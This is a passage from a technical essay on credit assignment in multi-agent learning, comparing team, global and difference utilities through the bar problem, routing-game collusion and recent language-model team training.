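The same thing can happen in the bar problem. In the example with 19 agents, one agent moved from a bar with six visitors to a bar with three, and G rose by 0.18. The agent gained 0.15. The five agents it left behind gained 0.33 in total because their bar was less crowded, and the three at the new bar lost 0.10 each. If the agent's team consisted of itself and two of those three, the team's total would fall by 0.05. The agent would therefore stay, although moving would raise both its local reward and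 G. A team difference utility for the same team would rise by 0.18.

In both examples, the action helps some agents and harms others. If an action affects all the other agents in the same direction, adding members to a team moves its total steadily towards the change in G, so a team that already agrees with G about that action will still agree as it grows. The action with the shared benefit of 0.3 meets this condition, but a move between bars usually doesn't, because it makes one bar less crowded and another more crowded.

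### Collusion in congestion games

Research on traffic has examined groups that act on their summed local rewards. In a routing game, players send traffic through a network whose links become slower as they fill up. Each player, such as a freight company or an internet provider, can split its traffic among several routes and wants to minimise its own total delay. Huang's *Collusion in Atomic Splittable Routing Games* uses a model of collusion that Hayrapetyan, Tardos and Wexler introduced in 2006. In this model, a coalition minimises only the total delay of its members' combined traffic, as a single player controlling all of it would.

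If each player's local reward is the negative of its delay, a coalition's team utility is the sum of its members' local rewards. The members choose jointly, so they don't compete with each other. Huang notes that earlier work had already shown, in several types of games, that total delay does not always fall when players merge, even though a coalition of everyone would choose the best possible flow.

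The two utilities do agree in an example from *Strategic decentralization in binary choice composite congestion games* (Wan, 2015). One unit of traffic travels from an origin to a destination by either of two routes. When a route carries an amount t, the cost per unit of traffic is t + 10 on the first route and 10t + 1 on the second. Wan compares the case where two players each control half of the traffic with the case where one of them splits into two independent halves. The cost functions also give the total cost when a single player controls all the traffic and when the travellers are each too small to affect congestion.

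| Who controls the traffic | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Each traveller separately | 10.09 |
| Three players, with 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 | 8.71 |
| Two players, with 1/2 each | 8.45 |
| One player | 8.25 |

Wan prints 8.28 for the two players, but the equilibrium flows in the paper give 8.45, and the comparison comes out the same way.

Total cost falls each time players merge, because a larger player takes account of the delay to more of the traffic. But when the two small players merge, G improves while their own joint cost rises from about 4.12 to 4.23. The merged player moves some of its traffic off the second route to reduce the delay for the rest. The other large player then uses the freed capacity, and its cost falls from 4.59 to 4.23. Wan proves that with two routes and convex, strictly increasing costs, splitting one player up never lowers the total cost, so the reverse merger never raises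 it.

The earlier *Coalitions in nonatomic network congestion games* (Wan, 2012) gives an even more favourable result for travellers who start out on their own. It covers networks with any number of parallel routes, where each traveller has a negligible effect on congestion. When some travellers form coalitions, the average cost falls for each coalition and for the travellers who stay outside. The outsiders have a lower average cost than any coalition, and a smaller coalition has a lower average cost than a larger one. With a single coalition, everyone's cost falls as the coalition grows.

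Larger networks need further conditions. The price of collusion is the total delay at the worst equilibrium after players form coalitions, divided by the total delay before, so a value above 1 means that collusion can do harm. Bhaskar, Fleischer and Huang (2010), in *The Price of Collusion in Series-Parallel Networks*, prove that it is at most 1 if all traffic has the same source and destination, the delay functions are convex, and the network is series-parallel, meaning it can be built by joining links end to end or side by side. Their baseline, as in the 2012 paper, is a crowd of travellers who each have negligible weight. They report that with several sources and destinations, the price of collusion can exceed 1 even if the delays are linear.

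Huang starts instead with players who already have appreciable amounts of traffic, and finds that merging some of them can raise the total delay even with one source and one destination. In one example, three players control 200, 20.9 and 0.1 units of traffic and share three parallel links, on which the delay at load x is 20x + 5000, x² + 500 and x¹¹. The total delay rises when the two smaller players merge.

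Before the merger, the smallest player sends all its traffic over the third link, where the delay is lowest. Afterwards, the merged player also considers how this affects the rest of its traffic on that link and moves a little traffic to the second. The large player moves traffic in the opposite direction and takes up most of the space on the third link. Huang's figures imply that the merged pair's cost is about 219 higher than its members' combined cost before the merger, and that the large player's cost is about 212 lower. Total cost rises from 1,558,626.97 to 1,558,633.35.

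The increase is about 0.0004 per cent. In a second example, on a five-link network known as the Braess graph, six small players merge into two groups of three beside one large player. Total cost rises from 75.09 to 75.12, or about 0.035 per cent, and this time costs rise for both the large player and the small ones. Huang built these examples to prove that merging players can do harm. They provide little evidence of how often it does or how severe the harm could be.

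Huang also proves that, with a single source and destination, merging cannot raise total cost if each link's delay is a straight-line function of its load and the network is "well-designed", meaning that the best possible flow never uses less of any link when total traffic grows. Series-parallel networks with convex delays are well-designed. The three-link example violates only the condition on delays, and the Braess example violates only the condition on the network, so neither condition can be dropped.

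Other results limit how bad an equilibrium can be, without comparing it to the situation before the merger. *Stackelberg Strategies and Collusion in Network Games with Splittable Flow* (Harks, 2011) shows that the price of anarchy in symmetric load-balancing games is at most m, the number of coalitions. Bhaskar and colleagues prove that with k players on a series-parallel network with one source and one destination, total delay at equilibrium is at most k times the minimum. Both bounds tighten as players merge and reach 1 when everyone is in a single coalition. This is consistent with Huang's examples, because the bound can fall while the actual cost rises.

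Difference utilities would remove the problem in Wan's and Huang's examples, because a player could improve its utility only by lowering the total cost. Traffic is divisible and the total cost is convex, so whenever a better flow exists, some player can lower the total by shifting a little of its own traffic. The players therefore cannot get trapped as they can with the two message formats. In Wan's network, the total cost would reach its minimum of 8.25 with either two or three players.

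## Whether an agent can see its own effect in a shared utility

In a large team, most of the variation in a shared reward comes from what the other agents did, which makes it hard for an agent to see the effect of its own move. An agent can therefore learn much faster from one utility than from another, even when both rank its moves the same way as the global utility G.

### Measuring learnability

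Tumer, in *Designing Agent Utilities for Coordinated, Scalable and Robust Multi-Agent Systems*, defines the learnability of a private utility as a ratio of two expected changes:

λ_i(g_i, z) = E[ |g_i(z) − g_i(z_-i + z'_i)| ] / E[ |g_i(z) − g_i(z'_-i + z_i)| ]

The numerator of λ_i is the signal, the average size of the change in g_i when agent i switches to an alternative action z'_i and the other agents keep their actions. The denominator is the noise, the average size of the change when agent i keeps its action and all the others switch to alternatives z'_-i. Both use absolute values so that rises and falls in g_i don't cancel. If λ_i is 1, the agent's own choice changes its utility as much, on average, as all the other agents' choices combined.

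Multiplying a utility by ten multiplies both averages in the learnability ratio by ten, so a designer cannot improve learnability by scaling up the rewards. The ratio also depends on which alternatives the designer considers and how likely she thinks they are, so it is most useful for comparing two utilities for the same agent in the same situation.

In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, Wolpert and Tumer invert the ratio, average it over alternatives and call the result "opacity". They prove that an agent's expected opacity limits how close its expected intelligence can come to 1. Low opacity is therefore necessary but not formally sufficient for consistently good choices. An agent with a clear signal may still learn slowly because it has too many actions to try.

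A utility that depended only on the agent's own action would have unlimited learnability, but it usually couldn't be fully factored. Wolpert and Tumer give an example in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* in which two agents each pick a number and G is the product. Picking a higher number raises G if the other agent's number is positive and lowers G if it is negative. A utility that depends only on the agent's own number ranks the choices in the same order in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. Wolpert and Tumer advise giving more weight to factoredness as the agents approach an equilibrium, so that the agents don't settle at the wrong one.

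### A hundred separate contributions

Suppose 100 agents each choose independently and at random between an action that adds 1 to G and one that adds nothing. Each contribution has a variance of 0.25, so G has a variance of 25 and each agent accounts for 1 per cent of it. An agent's individual difference utility subtracts the other 99 contributions, so all the remaining variance comes from that agent. The team difference utility of a team of five still includes the four teammates' contributions, so each agent accounts for 20 per cent of its variance.

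| Private utility | Agent's share of the variance | Learnability | Trials needed of each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual difference utility | 100% | unlimited | 1 |
| Team difference utility, team of five | 20% | 0.46 | 8 |
| G | 1% | 0.09 | 198 |

The learnability figures are averages over all arrangements of the agents, with the alternative actions also chosen at random. The last column shows how many times an agent must try each action before the true difference of 1 between them is twice its standard error, a common rough threshold for telling a real difference from chance.

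All three utilities are fully factored. When agents have full information and their contributions add up, the individual difference utility is as well aligned as the team version and easier to learn, so sharing a utility only adds noise. A team utility can be worth using only when one of these conditions fails, for instance because the agents cannot observe enough to compute their individual utilities.

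When contributions interact, the subtraction may leave some of the noise behind. How much remains depends on whether agent i's presence changes the others' effect on G. In Wolpert and Tumer's example, G is US gross domestic product and the agent is John Doe in Peoria, Illinois. Jane Smith in Los Angeles has practically the same effect on GDP with or without him, so her effect appears in both terms of his difference utility and cancels, even though the economy is far from a simple sum of individual contributions.

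### The gap in larger systems

Wolpert and Tumer make this precise with gradients, which record how sensitive a function is to small changes in each agent's action. Agent i's own effect is the same in D_i and in G, so the advantage of D_i depends only on the noise:

λ_i(D_i) / λ_i(G) = ‖∇G(z)‖ / ‖∇G(z) − ∇G(z_-i + f_i)‖

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the actions of all agents except i, and the double bars denote its length. In the bar problem with 168 agents spread evenly over seven nights, six nights drop out of the denominator because agent i doesn't attend them. This improves the ratio by a factor of √7, or about 2.6. On the night agent i attends, one more visitor lowers the value at a rate of 0.055 with 24 people present and 0.061 with 23. These rates nearly cancel, which improves the ratio by another factor of 8.6.

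Together they make the difference utility about 23 times as learnable as G. Wolpert and Tumer print "approximately 11", but their formula gives 23 for their experiment, which has 168 agents and c = 6. It gives 11 for 84 agents and c = 3, so the printed figure may come from an earlier version of the problem.

In the experiment, agents that received G learned far more slowly than those that received the difference reward, which is consistent with the direction of this calculation. The gap was smaller when only one night counted, because moves among the other six nights then left G unchanged and added no noise.

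Wolpert and colleagues also varied the number of agents in this one-night version and compared the results after 2,000 weeks. G worked well with few agents, but its performance fell as the population grew, while the difference reward's performance barely changed. The equal share did badly at every size, as one would expect because its main fault is misalignment. They report that G had significantly more difficulty when all seven nights counted.

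Using the same learning settings for all three rewards may have put G at a disadvantage, because the best "temperature", which controls how much an agent explores, depends on the size of the rewards. In *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Wolpert and Tumer later ran a test with 60 agents and each reward at its best temperature. The best temperature for G was about ten times that for the difference rewards. G still performed poorly in all six variants of the problem, in which agents attended between one and six nights a week, so poor tuning cannot explain the whole gap.

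In the same test, a difference utility that used "attend every night" as the fixed action did badly when agents attended only a few nights, even though it was fully factored. Tumer found a related weakness in a problem with up to 1,000 agents, each of which decided whether its imperfect measuring device should join a group. G rose as the group's average error approached zero. Agents that received G had trouble learning even when there were only 50 of them. The difference reward with "absent" as the fixed action performed better than a centralised search at 50 agents, but its performance began to decline at 100 and was worse than the search's at 1,000.

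An agent that leaves its device out is already absent, so its reward is zero whether or not that was a good decision, and it learned nothing from about half of its trials. The contributions also interact, since a device that reads too high helps only if the rest of the group reads too low. A variant that subtracts the average of G over the agent's two options, a form of what Wolpert and Tumer call the aristocrat utility, still gave a clear signal with 1,000 agents. Tumer's runs lasted only 200 steps, so they show how fast the agents learned but not how well they would eventually have performed.

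### Lazy agents

An agent may learn to do nothing if its reward looks much the same whether it works or not. Early papers on value decomposition, in which an algorithm learns to split the team's expected reward into a term for each agent, reported this as the "lazy agent" problem. One agent learned something useful, while another that received the same reward hardly acted.

Noise can produce a lazy agent, but so can a clear signal. Suppose one robot already makes ten deliveries an hour. A second, untrained robot gets in its way and lowers the total to eight, though with practice the two could make sixteen. If both are rewarded with the total, the second robot receives 10 for staying parked and 8 for trying, so it learns to stay parked. An individual difference utility with "parked" as the fixed action would not help, because the robot would then receive 0 for parking and −2 for trying. As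 with the two message formats, performance has to get worse before the agents can reach the better arrangement.

Maximising G can also require some agents to be idle, like those that crowd into one night at the optimum of the bar problem. A designer who sees an inactive agent should first check whether G would rise if that agent did more.

Researchers first described this problem in small systems, but it also occurs in larger ones. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) calls lazy agents a persistent challenge in both classical multi-agent learning and teams of language models. It reviews attempts to measure how much one agent's message influences later decisions, for example by regenerating the message or suppressing the model's attention to it. An agent whose messages change nothing can then receive less credit.

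Other results suggest that a shared reward does not have to produce lazy agents. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2020 and 2022 in which agents trained only on the team reward with PPO, a standard algorithm, performed as well as agents trained with methods built for credit assignment. In the paper's own system, a language model plays a chief executive that can hire up to eight specialists, and the whole organisation shares one reward for the task. During training, the share of attempts in which agents reviewed each other's work rose from 40 to 67 per cent.

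This is weaker evidence against laziness than it looks. Zarov and colleagues subtracted a penalty when the chief executive hired fewer specialists than its budget allowed, so the task reward alone did not decide the size of the team. All the agents also use the same model weights, so every agent benefits from what any of them learns, and a specialist can be lazy only if the model learns to be lazy in that role. In the older systems, one network could become competent while another stopped developing.

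### Averaging the noise away

One objection is that noise is a problem only for learners with too little data. The other agents' contributions are as likely to make an action look better as to make it look worse, so they cancel out over enough trials. Current training methods collect thousands of attempts before each change to a model, whereas the agents in the bar problem adjusted their estimates every week.

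The objection is mathematically correct, but averaging takes more rounds as the team grows. In the example with 100 agents, an agent that receives G needs 198 trials of each action, or about 396 rounds. All the agents can learn from the same rounds, but each acts in every round, so the total is 39,600 actions. With teams of five, the 100 agents need 16 rounds and 1,600 actions. With individual difference utilities, they need only two rounds and 200 actions if each agent tries both options. Doubling the population roughly doubles the rounds needed with G and quadruples the actions.

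Many of these extra trials are avoidable if the designer can already measure what each agent contributed. Le and Ta point out that a designer can add individual rewards into a team reward but can't recover them from the total. If she keeps only the total, she needs extra trials to work out each agent's contribution.

Averaging also assumes that the other agents' behaviour stays roughly constant. When all the agents are learning, old rewards reflect behaviour that has since changed. Tumer therefore gave recent rewards more weight, which limits how much noise an agent can average out. He also had the agents start learning a few at a time, because the sudden change when they all started together slowed learning significantly. Large batches avoid this problem if every agent's behaviour stays fixed while the designer collects the data.

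Teams made of copies of one model have a further advantage if the copies do interchangeable work and their contributions add up, because the number of attempts they need does not have to grow with the team. With k copies, each attempt tests the common policy k times, so the signal about how to change it is k times as large as with one agent. The noise is also k times as large. It grows by a factor of √k because the update adds up k agents' actions, and by another √k because the shared reward contains k contributions. The ratio of signal to noise therefore stays the same as the team grows.

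Each attempt still takes k times as many resources. With individual difference utilities, the noise would grow only by a factor of √k, and about 1/k as many attempts would give the same precision. The advantage of copying also disappears for behaviour that belongs to a single role, such as deciding whom to hire, because each attempt tests that behaviour once while the noise in the shared reward still grows with the team.

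### What a central critic can remove

A critic is a learned estimate of the reward to expect in a given situation. The training algorithm subtracts this estimate from the actual reward, so that an agent is not credited or blamed for how easy or hard its task is. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which one critic uses the global state and all the agents' observations during training. After training, each agent acts on its own observations.

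In the example with 100 agents, such a critic would predict a reward of 50 in every round. Subtracting 50 each time removes none of the noise, because the noise comes from the other agents' actions in that round rather than from their situation. To remove it, the critic would have to take those actions as input and estimate the average G given them. Subtracting that estimate could solve the noise problem, but it would replace the shared signal with one that differs for each agent and approximates an individual difference utility. The critic would also have to learn its estimates from data, and each additional agent would add more inputs.

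Besides using a critic, the 2026 paper adds agent-specific rewards to the shared reward to make learning more efficient when training time is limited.

### Shared rewards at the scale of language models

*s³* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) replaces the critic with a comparison between teams. Eight separate teams attempt the same problem, and the algorithm compares each team's reward with the average of the eight. It then gives the same credit to every token a team's members generated. Over many problems, the credit for behaviour equally common in successful and failed teams cancels out, so behaviour more common in successful teams becomes more frequent.

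Jha and colleagues used a task in which each agent holds a private number and the team succeeds if any member submits the complete sorted list. Teams trained this way with four agents solved over 25 times as many problems as the strongest alternative when tested with eight. In a second task, a search through a maze of rooms, communication cut repeated work by nearly half. Agents rewarded for their own success coordinated less well.

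That result doesn't count against difference utilities, because the experiment did not test one. An agent's own success is a local reward, which leaves out the benefit to a teammate who receives a useful message, so the agents had a reason to save their tokens instead of helping. A difference utility would have included that benefit. The result is also weak evidence about noise in large teams, since every team had four members during training and larger teams, of up to sixteen, appeared only in the tests.

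Zarov and colleagues trained larger teams, of up to nine agents, on tasks that could last more than five hours. They gave every token from a team the same credit, without estimating what each agent contributed. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks not used in training rose from 46.3 to 51.8 per cent. Some of this gain may reflect better individual work, because the model also improved when it worked alone. The result still shows that a shared reward can train a team of this size.

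Each training step used 200 groups of 16 attempts at first, and later up to 900 groups, or 14,400 attempts. Zarov and colleagues report that even these batches were small compared with the critical batch size, the point beyond which more data per step brings little further benefit, and that the critical size rose during training. They did not compare the shared reward with separate credit for each agent, so it is impossible to tell from their results how many of those attempts were used to average out the effects of teammates.

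For its Kimi K2.5 model, the Kimi team trained only the agent that hands out the work and kept the subagents fixed, citing ambiguous credit assignment and unstable training. This removes the need to divide credit among several learners, but the subagents cannot learn to work together better.

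## Teams that pool information

An agent can subtract the effects of other agents from its utility only if it knows what they did. Agogino and Tumer studied agents that know too little to do this and tested whether teams could make up for the missing information. They first described the work in a two-page conference paper in 2003 and published the full article in 2006.

In their version of the bar problem, agents cannot count the people around them, and an agent learns where another went only if the two can talk. Each agent can talk to a fixed fraction B of the population, called the communication level. At B = 1, an agent can compute its difference utility exactly, while at B = 0 it knows only its own choice.

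### Four approximate utilities

For agent i, the joint action z splits into an observed part z_o, which always includes the agent's own action, and a hidden part z_h. When the agent computes the subtracted term, it can "truncate" the hidden part, treating the hidden agents as absent, or replace it with an estimate, ẑ_h = E[z_h | z_o]. For the first term, it can use the same truncated or estimated joint action, or it can use the true value of G if somebody measures it and broadcasts it to every agent.

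Agogino and Tumer combine these options into four utilities. Their companion paper, *Overcoming Communication Restrictions in Collectives*, rates each one for factoredness and learnability.

| Utility | Formula | Factoredness | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast-truncated | G(z) − G(z_o − z_i) | Full | Low |
| Doubly truncated | G(z_o) − G(z_o − z_i) | Partial, low | High |
| Broadcast-estimated | G(z) − G(z_o + ẑ_h − z_i) | Full | Low |
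| Doubly estimated | G(z_o + ẑ_h) − G(z_o + ẑ_h − z_i) | Partial, high | High |

Suppose that ten agents, including agent i, are at a bar, and that agent i can talk to a third of the others and hears from three of its nine companions. Its true difference utility is −0.13, because the bar is already too full. With the doubly truncated utility, it counts only four visitors and credits itself with 1.80 − 1.65 = +0.15. With the doubly estimated utility, it multiplies the three companions by three, adds itself, and gets the correct value of −0.13. If it had heard from only one companion, it would have estimated four visitors and again credited itself with +0.15.

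The broadcast-estimated utility is fully factored only if the estimate does not depend on the agent's own action. The article's estimate divides the number of visible visitors by B. If the agent included itself in that number at B = 0.1, the estimate would add nine nonexistent visitors to whichever bar it chose, and the subtracted term would change with its choice. The article does not say how the experiments handled this. The calculations below assume that the agent divides the number of other visible visitors by B and then adds one for itself.

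### Why partial information can add noise

The broadcast utilities are noisy because their first term counts every visitor, while the subtracted term counts only the visitors agent i can see. Suppose a distant bar has eight visitors, of whom agent i can see four. When a ninth arrives, G falls by 0.13. If agent i can see the newcomer, the subtracted term rises by 0.04 because it now counts five visitors, so the broadcast-truncated utility falls by 0.17. If agent i cannot see the newcomer, the utility falls by 0.13, the same as G. The subtraction removes none of the noise from this arrival in either case.

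The broadcast-estimated utility does little better here. At B = 0.5, a visible newcomer counts as two agents, so the estimated crowd goes from eight to ten and the subtracted term falls by 0.26. The utility therefore rises by 0.13, although G falls by 0.13.

The additive example with 100 agents gives a general formula for this effect. A visible agent's contribution appears once in G and 1/B times in the subtracted term, which leaves a multiple of 1 − 1/B. A hidden agent's contribution remains in full. Since a fraction B of the agents are visible, the noise variance, relative to that of G, is

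B(1 − 1/B)² + (1 − B) = (1 − B)/B

The estimate reduces the variance only when B is above one half. At B = 0.7, it removes more than half of the variance, but at B = 0.4 it increases the variance by 50 per cent. Agogino and Tumer report a similar threshold in their system, where combining G with partial information by standard methods improved on G alone only when agents could see more than 60 per cent of the system.

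A better estimate would have a lower threshold. An agent could average the attendance it had seen over many weeks instead of scaling up what it saw in the latest week. Agogino and Tumer acknowledge that their procedure is extremely simple and does not use the information an agent has gathered over time.

The doubly estimated utility avoids most of this noise because both of its terms use the same estimate. The contributions of all bars except the agent's own cancel out, even if their estimates are wrong. An error in the estimate for the agent's own bar remains and can misalign the utility with G.

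### Results without teams

Agogino and Tumer tested the four utilities with 100 agents and c = 5. They ran each setting 25 times for 1,000 weeks. The article does not give the number of bars, so it is unclear how far the population exceeded the number of good places.

At high communication levels, all four utilities approached the exact difference utility and performed alike. At very low levels, below about 10 per cent, the broadcast utilities did best. Their subtracted term was almost zero, so the agents in effect received G, which gave moderately good results. The broadcast-truncated utility did worse at 50 per cent than at 5 per cent because its subtracted term had become large enough to matter but was too inaccurate to cancel the noise.

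The doubly estimated utility performed best at most intermediate levels, even though it is not fully factored. At 40 per cent, agents using it learned much faster than those using the other utilities, while agents using the doubly truncated utility hardly improved.

At 70 per cent, agents with the doubly truncated utility raised G at first, but it then fell as they kept learning and was still falling after 1,000 weeks. Their learning signal was clear, but it taught them behaviour that lowered G. The truncated utility turns negative only when an agent sees five other visitors at its bar. At 70 per cent, that takes about seven actual companions, so a bar that already has its ideal five visitors still appears to have room. Agents with the broadcast utilities didn't learn the wrong behaviour, but noise made their learning stall early.

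In the results section, Agogino and Tumer say that the doubly estimated utility got up to 75 per cent closer to the optimum than utilities with the same information. In the abstract, they describe this as a performance improvement of up to 75 per cent, which is a different quantity. If a rival utility reaches 0.60 on a scale where the optimum is 1, closing three quarters of the gap raises performance to 0.90, an improvement of 50 per cent, while an improvement of 75 per cent would raise it to 1.05, which is above the optimum.

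### Pooling and the best team size

Even the doubly estimated utility could not perform well when agents observed very little. Agogino and Tumer therefore divided the agents into teams of roughly equal size, whose members shared a utility and pooled their information.

The article does not print the formulas for teams. Its discussion implies that the whole team takes the place of agent i in the subtracted term, so the doubly estimated version would be

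U_T(z) = G(z_oT + ẑ_hT) − G(z_oT + ẑ_hT − z_T)

where z_oT is everything that at least one member can observe, ẑ_hT is the estimate of the rest, and z_T holds the team's own actions. If nothing is hidden, this is the team difference utility with "absent" as the fixed action.

Suppose that each agent can talk to a random 10 per cent of the others. The probability that no member of a team of five can talk to a given outsider is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. The team can therefore reach about 41 per cent of the outsiders, and a team of ten can reach 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

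The next table shows this effect on an agent at a bar with ten visitors. The agent's true difference utility is −0.13. The third column gives the average value the agent would calculate for its own contribution from its team's pooled information. The last column gives each member's share of the variance in a team difference utility, taken from the additive example.

| Team size | Share of outsiders seen | Estimated contribution of the agent | Each member's share of the variance |
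|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | +0.26 | 100% |
| 5 | 41% | −0.08 | 20% |
| 10 | 65% | −0.12 | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | −0.13 | 5% |
| 100 | no outsiders | −0.13 | 1% |

An agent without a team has a 39 per cent chance of seeing none of its nine companions. It then believes it is alone at the bar and credits itself with 0.82. These large errors outweigh the weeks in which it sees that the bar is crowded, so its average is positive, and more experience would not correct it. In a team of five, the average has the right sign. A team of ten gets almost all of the improvement, but each member's share of the variance keeps shrinking as the team grows.

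This fits Agogino and Tumer's finding that, at most communication levels, the best team size was between one agent and the whole population, typically about five or ten. The arithmetic also suggests that the best size should fall when each agent sees more on its own. If each agent can talk to 40 per cent of the others, a team of two already sees 64 per cent of the agents outside it, and a team of five sees 92 per cent.

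The arithmetic relies on teammates having independent contacts. Agogino and Tumer justify their definition of a team partly by pointing to geographically clustered agents, but such agents may well see the same things. If all ten members of a team could talk to the same 10 per cent of the population, pooling would add only what each member knows about itself. A designer with a choice would therefore want teammates that see different things, even if communication within the team then took more resources.

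Medium-sized teams do better for different reasons depending on the utility. With the doubly estimated and doubly truncated utilities, a larger team improves factoredness by making the first term more accurate, but it reduces learnability. The broadcast utilities are fully factored at any team size, but noise remains in small teams because members cannot see enough agents to subtract their effects, and in large teams because the subtraction removes the whole team's actions, so teammates' effects no longer cancel.

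The choice of utility still mattered when agents worked in teams. At 10 per cent communication, the doubly estimated utility was best for most team sizes, and the fully factored utilities beat it only in very small teams. Its lead grew when Agogino and Tumer cut the learning time to an eighth, as expected if the advantage comes from a cleaner signal. In very large teams, no agents are hidden, so all four utilities converge.

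### A harder version with four steps

In a second set of experiments, an agent could no longer go straight to any bar. Each week it could either stay at its bar or move to one next door. Each episode lasted four weeks, and the agent received a reward only at the end, based on the last bar it had chosen. It was then put back at a random position. The agent therefore had to learn a sequence of four moves from a single reward. It used Sarsa, a standard reinforcement-learning method that passes the value of a later reward back to the moves that led to it. Each run again had 1,000 episodes, which now meant 4,000 weeks.

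Agents in large teams did not learn at all. In the original problem, a single team of all the agents had still achieved moderate results, since this amounts to giving every agent G. Agogino and Tumer attribute the difference to noise that builds up at each step. An agent may know the right moves for the last three weeks and still end up at the wrong bar because it learned a bad first move from a noisy utility.

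Exploration made this worse. Each agent still chose at random 5 per cent of the time, but it now made four choices per episode, so the probability of at least one random choice was 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent. In a typical episode, about 19 of the 100 agents therefore explored, compared with five in the original problem. The random starting positions added further variation.

At 5 per cent communication, only the doubly estimated utility was effective. For most team sizes, the others did little better than random behaviour. The broadcast utilities had been a reasonable choice at this level in the original problem because they fell back on G, but here G was too noisy to learn from.

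In *Dynamic Partnership Formation for Multi-Rover Coordination*, Knudson and Tumer studied simulated rovers that form partnerships as they work. The rovers did significantly better when each pursued an objective that it could compute locally and that was aligned with the global objective than when they pursued the global objective itself. This advantage grew as the task became more complex. Knudson and Tumer also found that encouraging rovers to coordinate worked better than strictly requiring it.

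### The 25 per cent gain

The abstract of the 2006 article says that forming teams to share information improves G by an additional 25 per cent when agents can communicate very little. In the concluding discussion, the gain from teams is up to 25 per cent, on top of the 75 per cent from better utilities. The abstract of the 2003 paper by Agogino and Tumer makes the same claim.

The only 25 per cent gain in the results section is at 10 per cent communication, where agents in teams with the doubly estimated utility did up to 25 per cent better than agents that all received G. The two groups differ in their utility as well as in their use of teams, so the figure doesn't measure what teams add. Measuring that would require comparing the doubly estimated utility with and without teams. Agogino and Tumer plot both cases but don't state the size of the difference, which could be larger or smaller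 than 25 per cent.

The two gains also cannot be added together. The 75 per cent is a share of the distance to the optimum, measured for agents without teams relative to utilities that used the same information. The 25 per cent is an increase in the global utility G, measured for agents in teams relative to a team game.

The finding that medium-sized teams do best comes from comparing team sizes for the same utility, so it does not depend on the 25 per cent figure. Tests of four utilities at many communication levels, with 25 runs of each setting, support it. But all the evidence comes from one research group and one family of problems. The companion paper uses the same 100 agents and reports the same 75 per cent, so it is a second account of the experiments without teams, not a replication.

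### Sharing a utility and sharing information

Enlarging a team changed both its members' utility and what they knew. Agogino and Tumer did not test agents that pool their knowledge but keep individual utilities, or agents that share a utility but not their knowledge, which would have separated the two effects.

Their own theory suggests that the benefit comes from the knowledge and that the shared utility is a cost. Suppose that the members of a team pooled what they knew, and each then calculated its own contribution:

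U_i(z) = G(z_oT + ẑ_hT) − G(z_oT + ẑ_hT − z_i)

The first term is the same as in the team version, so this utility gains just as much from the better estimate. But it subtracts only agent i's action, so the teammates' contributions stay in both terms and largely cancel. The agent would therefore have the information of a large team and nearly as clear a signal as an agent on its own.

If this is right, teams of five to ten did best only because the experiments tied information to a shared utility. With individual utilities, a larger pool would always be at least as good as a smaller one, as long as sharing information required no resources. If all 100 agents pooled their information, each would have its exact difference utility.

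Agogino and Tumer combined teams with information sharing because teammates with a shared utility have a reason to share what they know, while agents with individual difference utilities may not. Suppose that agent i is at a bar with three visitors, where its difference utility is 0.31, and agent j is in a huge crowd elsewhere, contributing almost nothing. If i tells j about the free places and j joins it, the global utility G rises by 0.15, but i's difference utility falls to 0.15 because i's presence now adds less to G. An agent that could choose what to tell others would therefore learn to withhold this information. If the two agents were a team, their team difference utility would rise from 0.31 to 0.46, so i would gain from sharing it.

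A shared utility may therefore be worth using, despite its noise, when agents decide for themselves what to reveal. The agents in these experiments could not decide, because the designer had built them to pool everything. Agogino and Tumer mention preliminary results in which agents that could choose whether to share had difficulty learning. What an agent could see in a given week depended on the choices of many others, which made its utility even noisier. The article gives no figures for these results and does not say whether the agents also shared a utility. But an incentive to share is evidently of limited use to agents that must first discover it through trial and error.

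Sharing information also carried no penalty. Agogino and Tumer note that a penalty that depends only on team size would cancel in a difference utility, because an agent cannot change the size of its team by choosing another bar. The agents would then learn exactly as before. The designer would still have to include the penalty in G when choosing the team size, and the penalty would favour smaller teams.

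### Pooling for rewards and pooling for decisions

In the bar problem, agents use the pooled information only to calculate their rewards after each round. When choosing a bar, an agent uses only its table of estimated rewards. A designer who trains the agents in simulation has a complete record of every round and could calculate exact difference utilities, even if the agents will see very little once deployed. The case for these teams is therefore strongest when agents have to keep learning after deployment.

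*R-MADDPG for Partially Observable Environments and Limited Communication* (2020) covers one side of the comparison that Agogino and Tumer left out, by keeping a joint team reward fixed and varying how much the agents can tell each other. In its task, two agents have to reach a goal at the same time. Each can send the other its position, and they share a budget of messages. With 200 messages, both can report at every step, and with 50 they can do so about a quarter of the time.

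In a task where two agents try to reach a goal together, memory made up for a large loss of communication. Agents trained with a version of MADDPG, a standard method, that adds memory did better with 20 messages than agents trained with ordinary MADDPG did with 200. With so few messages, one agent with memory would hover in place, or even move away from the goal, until the other was close enough for them to arrive together. Because the experiment had only two agents, it cannot show how information trades off against the noise of a large team.

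*Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teams* (2022), a review, says that communication can help with partial observation by adding to what each robot knows. But in larger teams, robots may receive more messages than they can handle, some of them contradictory, which in effect adds noise to their observations. This "chatter problem", as the review calls it, did not arise in the bar experiments because pooled reports only added to a count.

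### Broadcasting totals

Agents may not need to know what every other agent did. In the problem of imperfect measuring devices discussed earlier, Tumer has the system broadcast the number of devices in use and the sum of their errors. Suppose 50 devices are in use and their errors add up to +5, an average of 0.10. A device with an error of +1 can calculate that the other 49 have a total error of +4, an average of 0.08, so the group would be better off if that device dropped out. Every agent can calculate a fully factored individual utility from the two broadcast numbers and its own error, however many other agents there are, without joining a team.

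The same solution would work in the bar problem. Whoever computes G must already know the attendance at every bar, and could broadcast those figures instead of G. Each agent could then calculate its exact difference utility from the attendance at its own bar. The restriction on communication is more realistic where G can be measured without knowing its parts. For example, a company's employees can look up the share price but not what their colleagues contributed to it.

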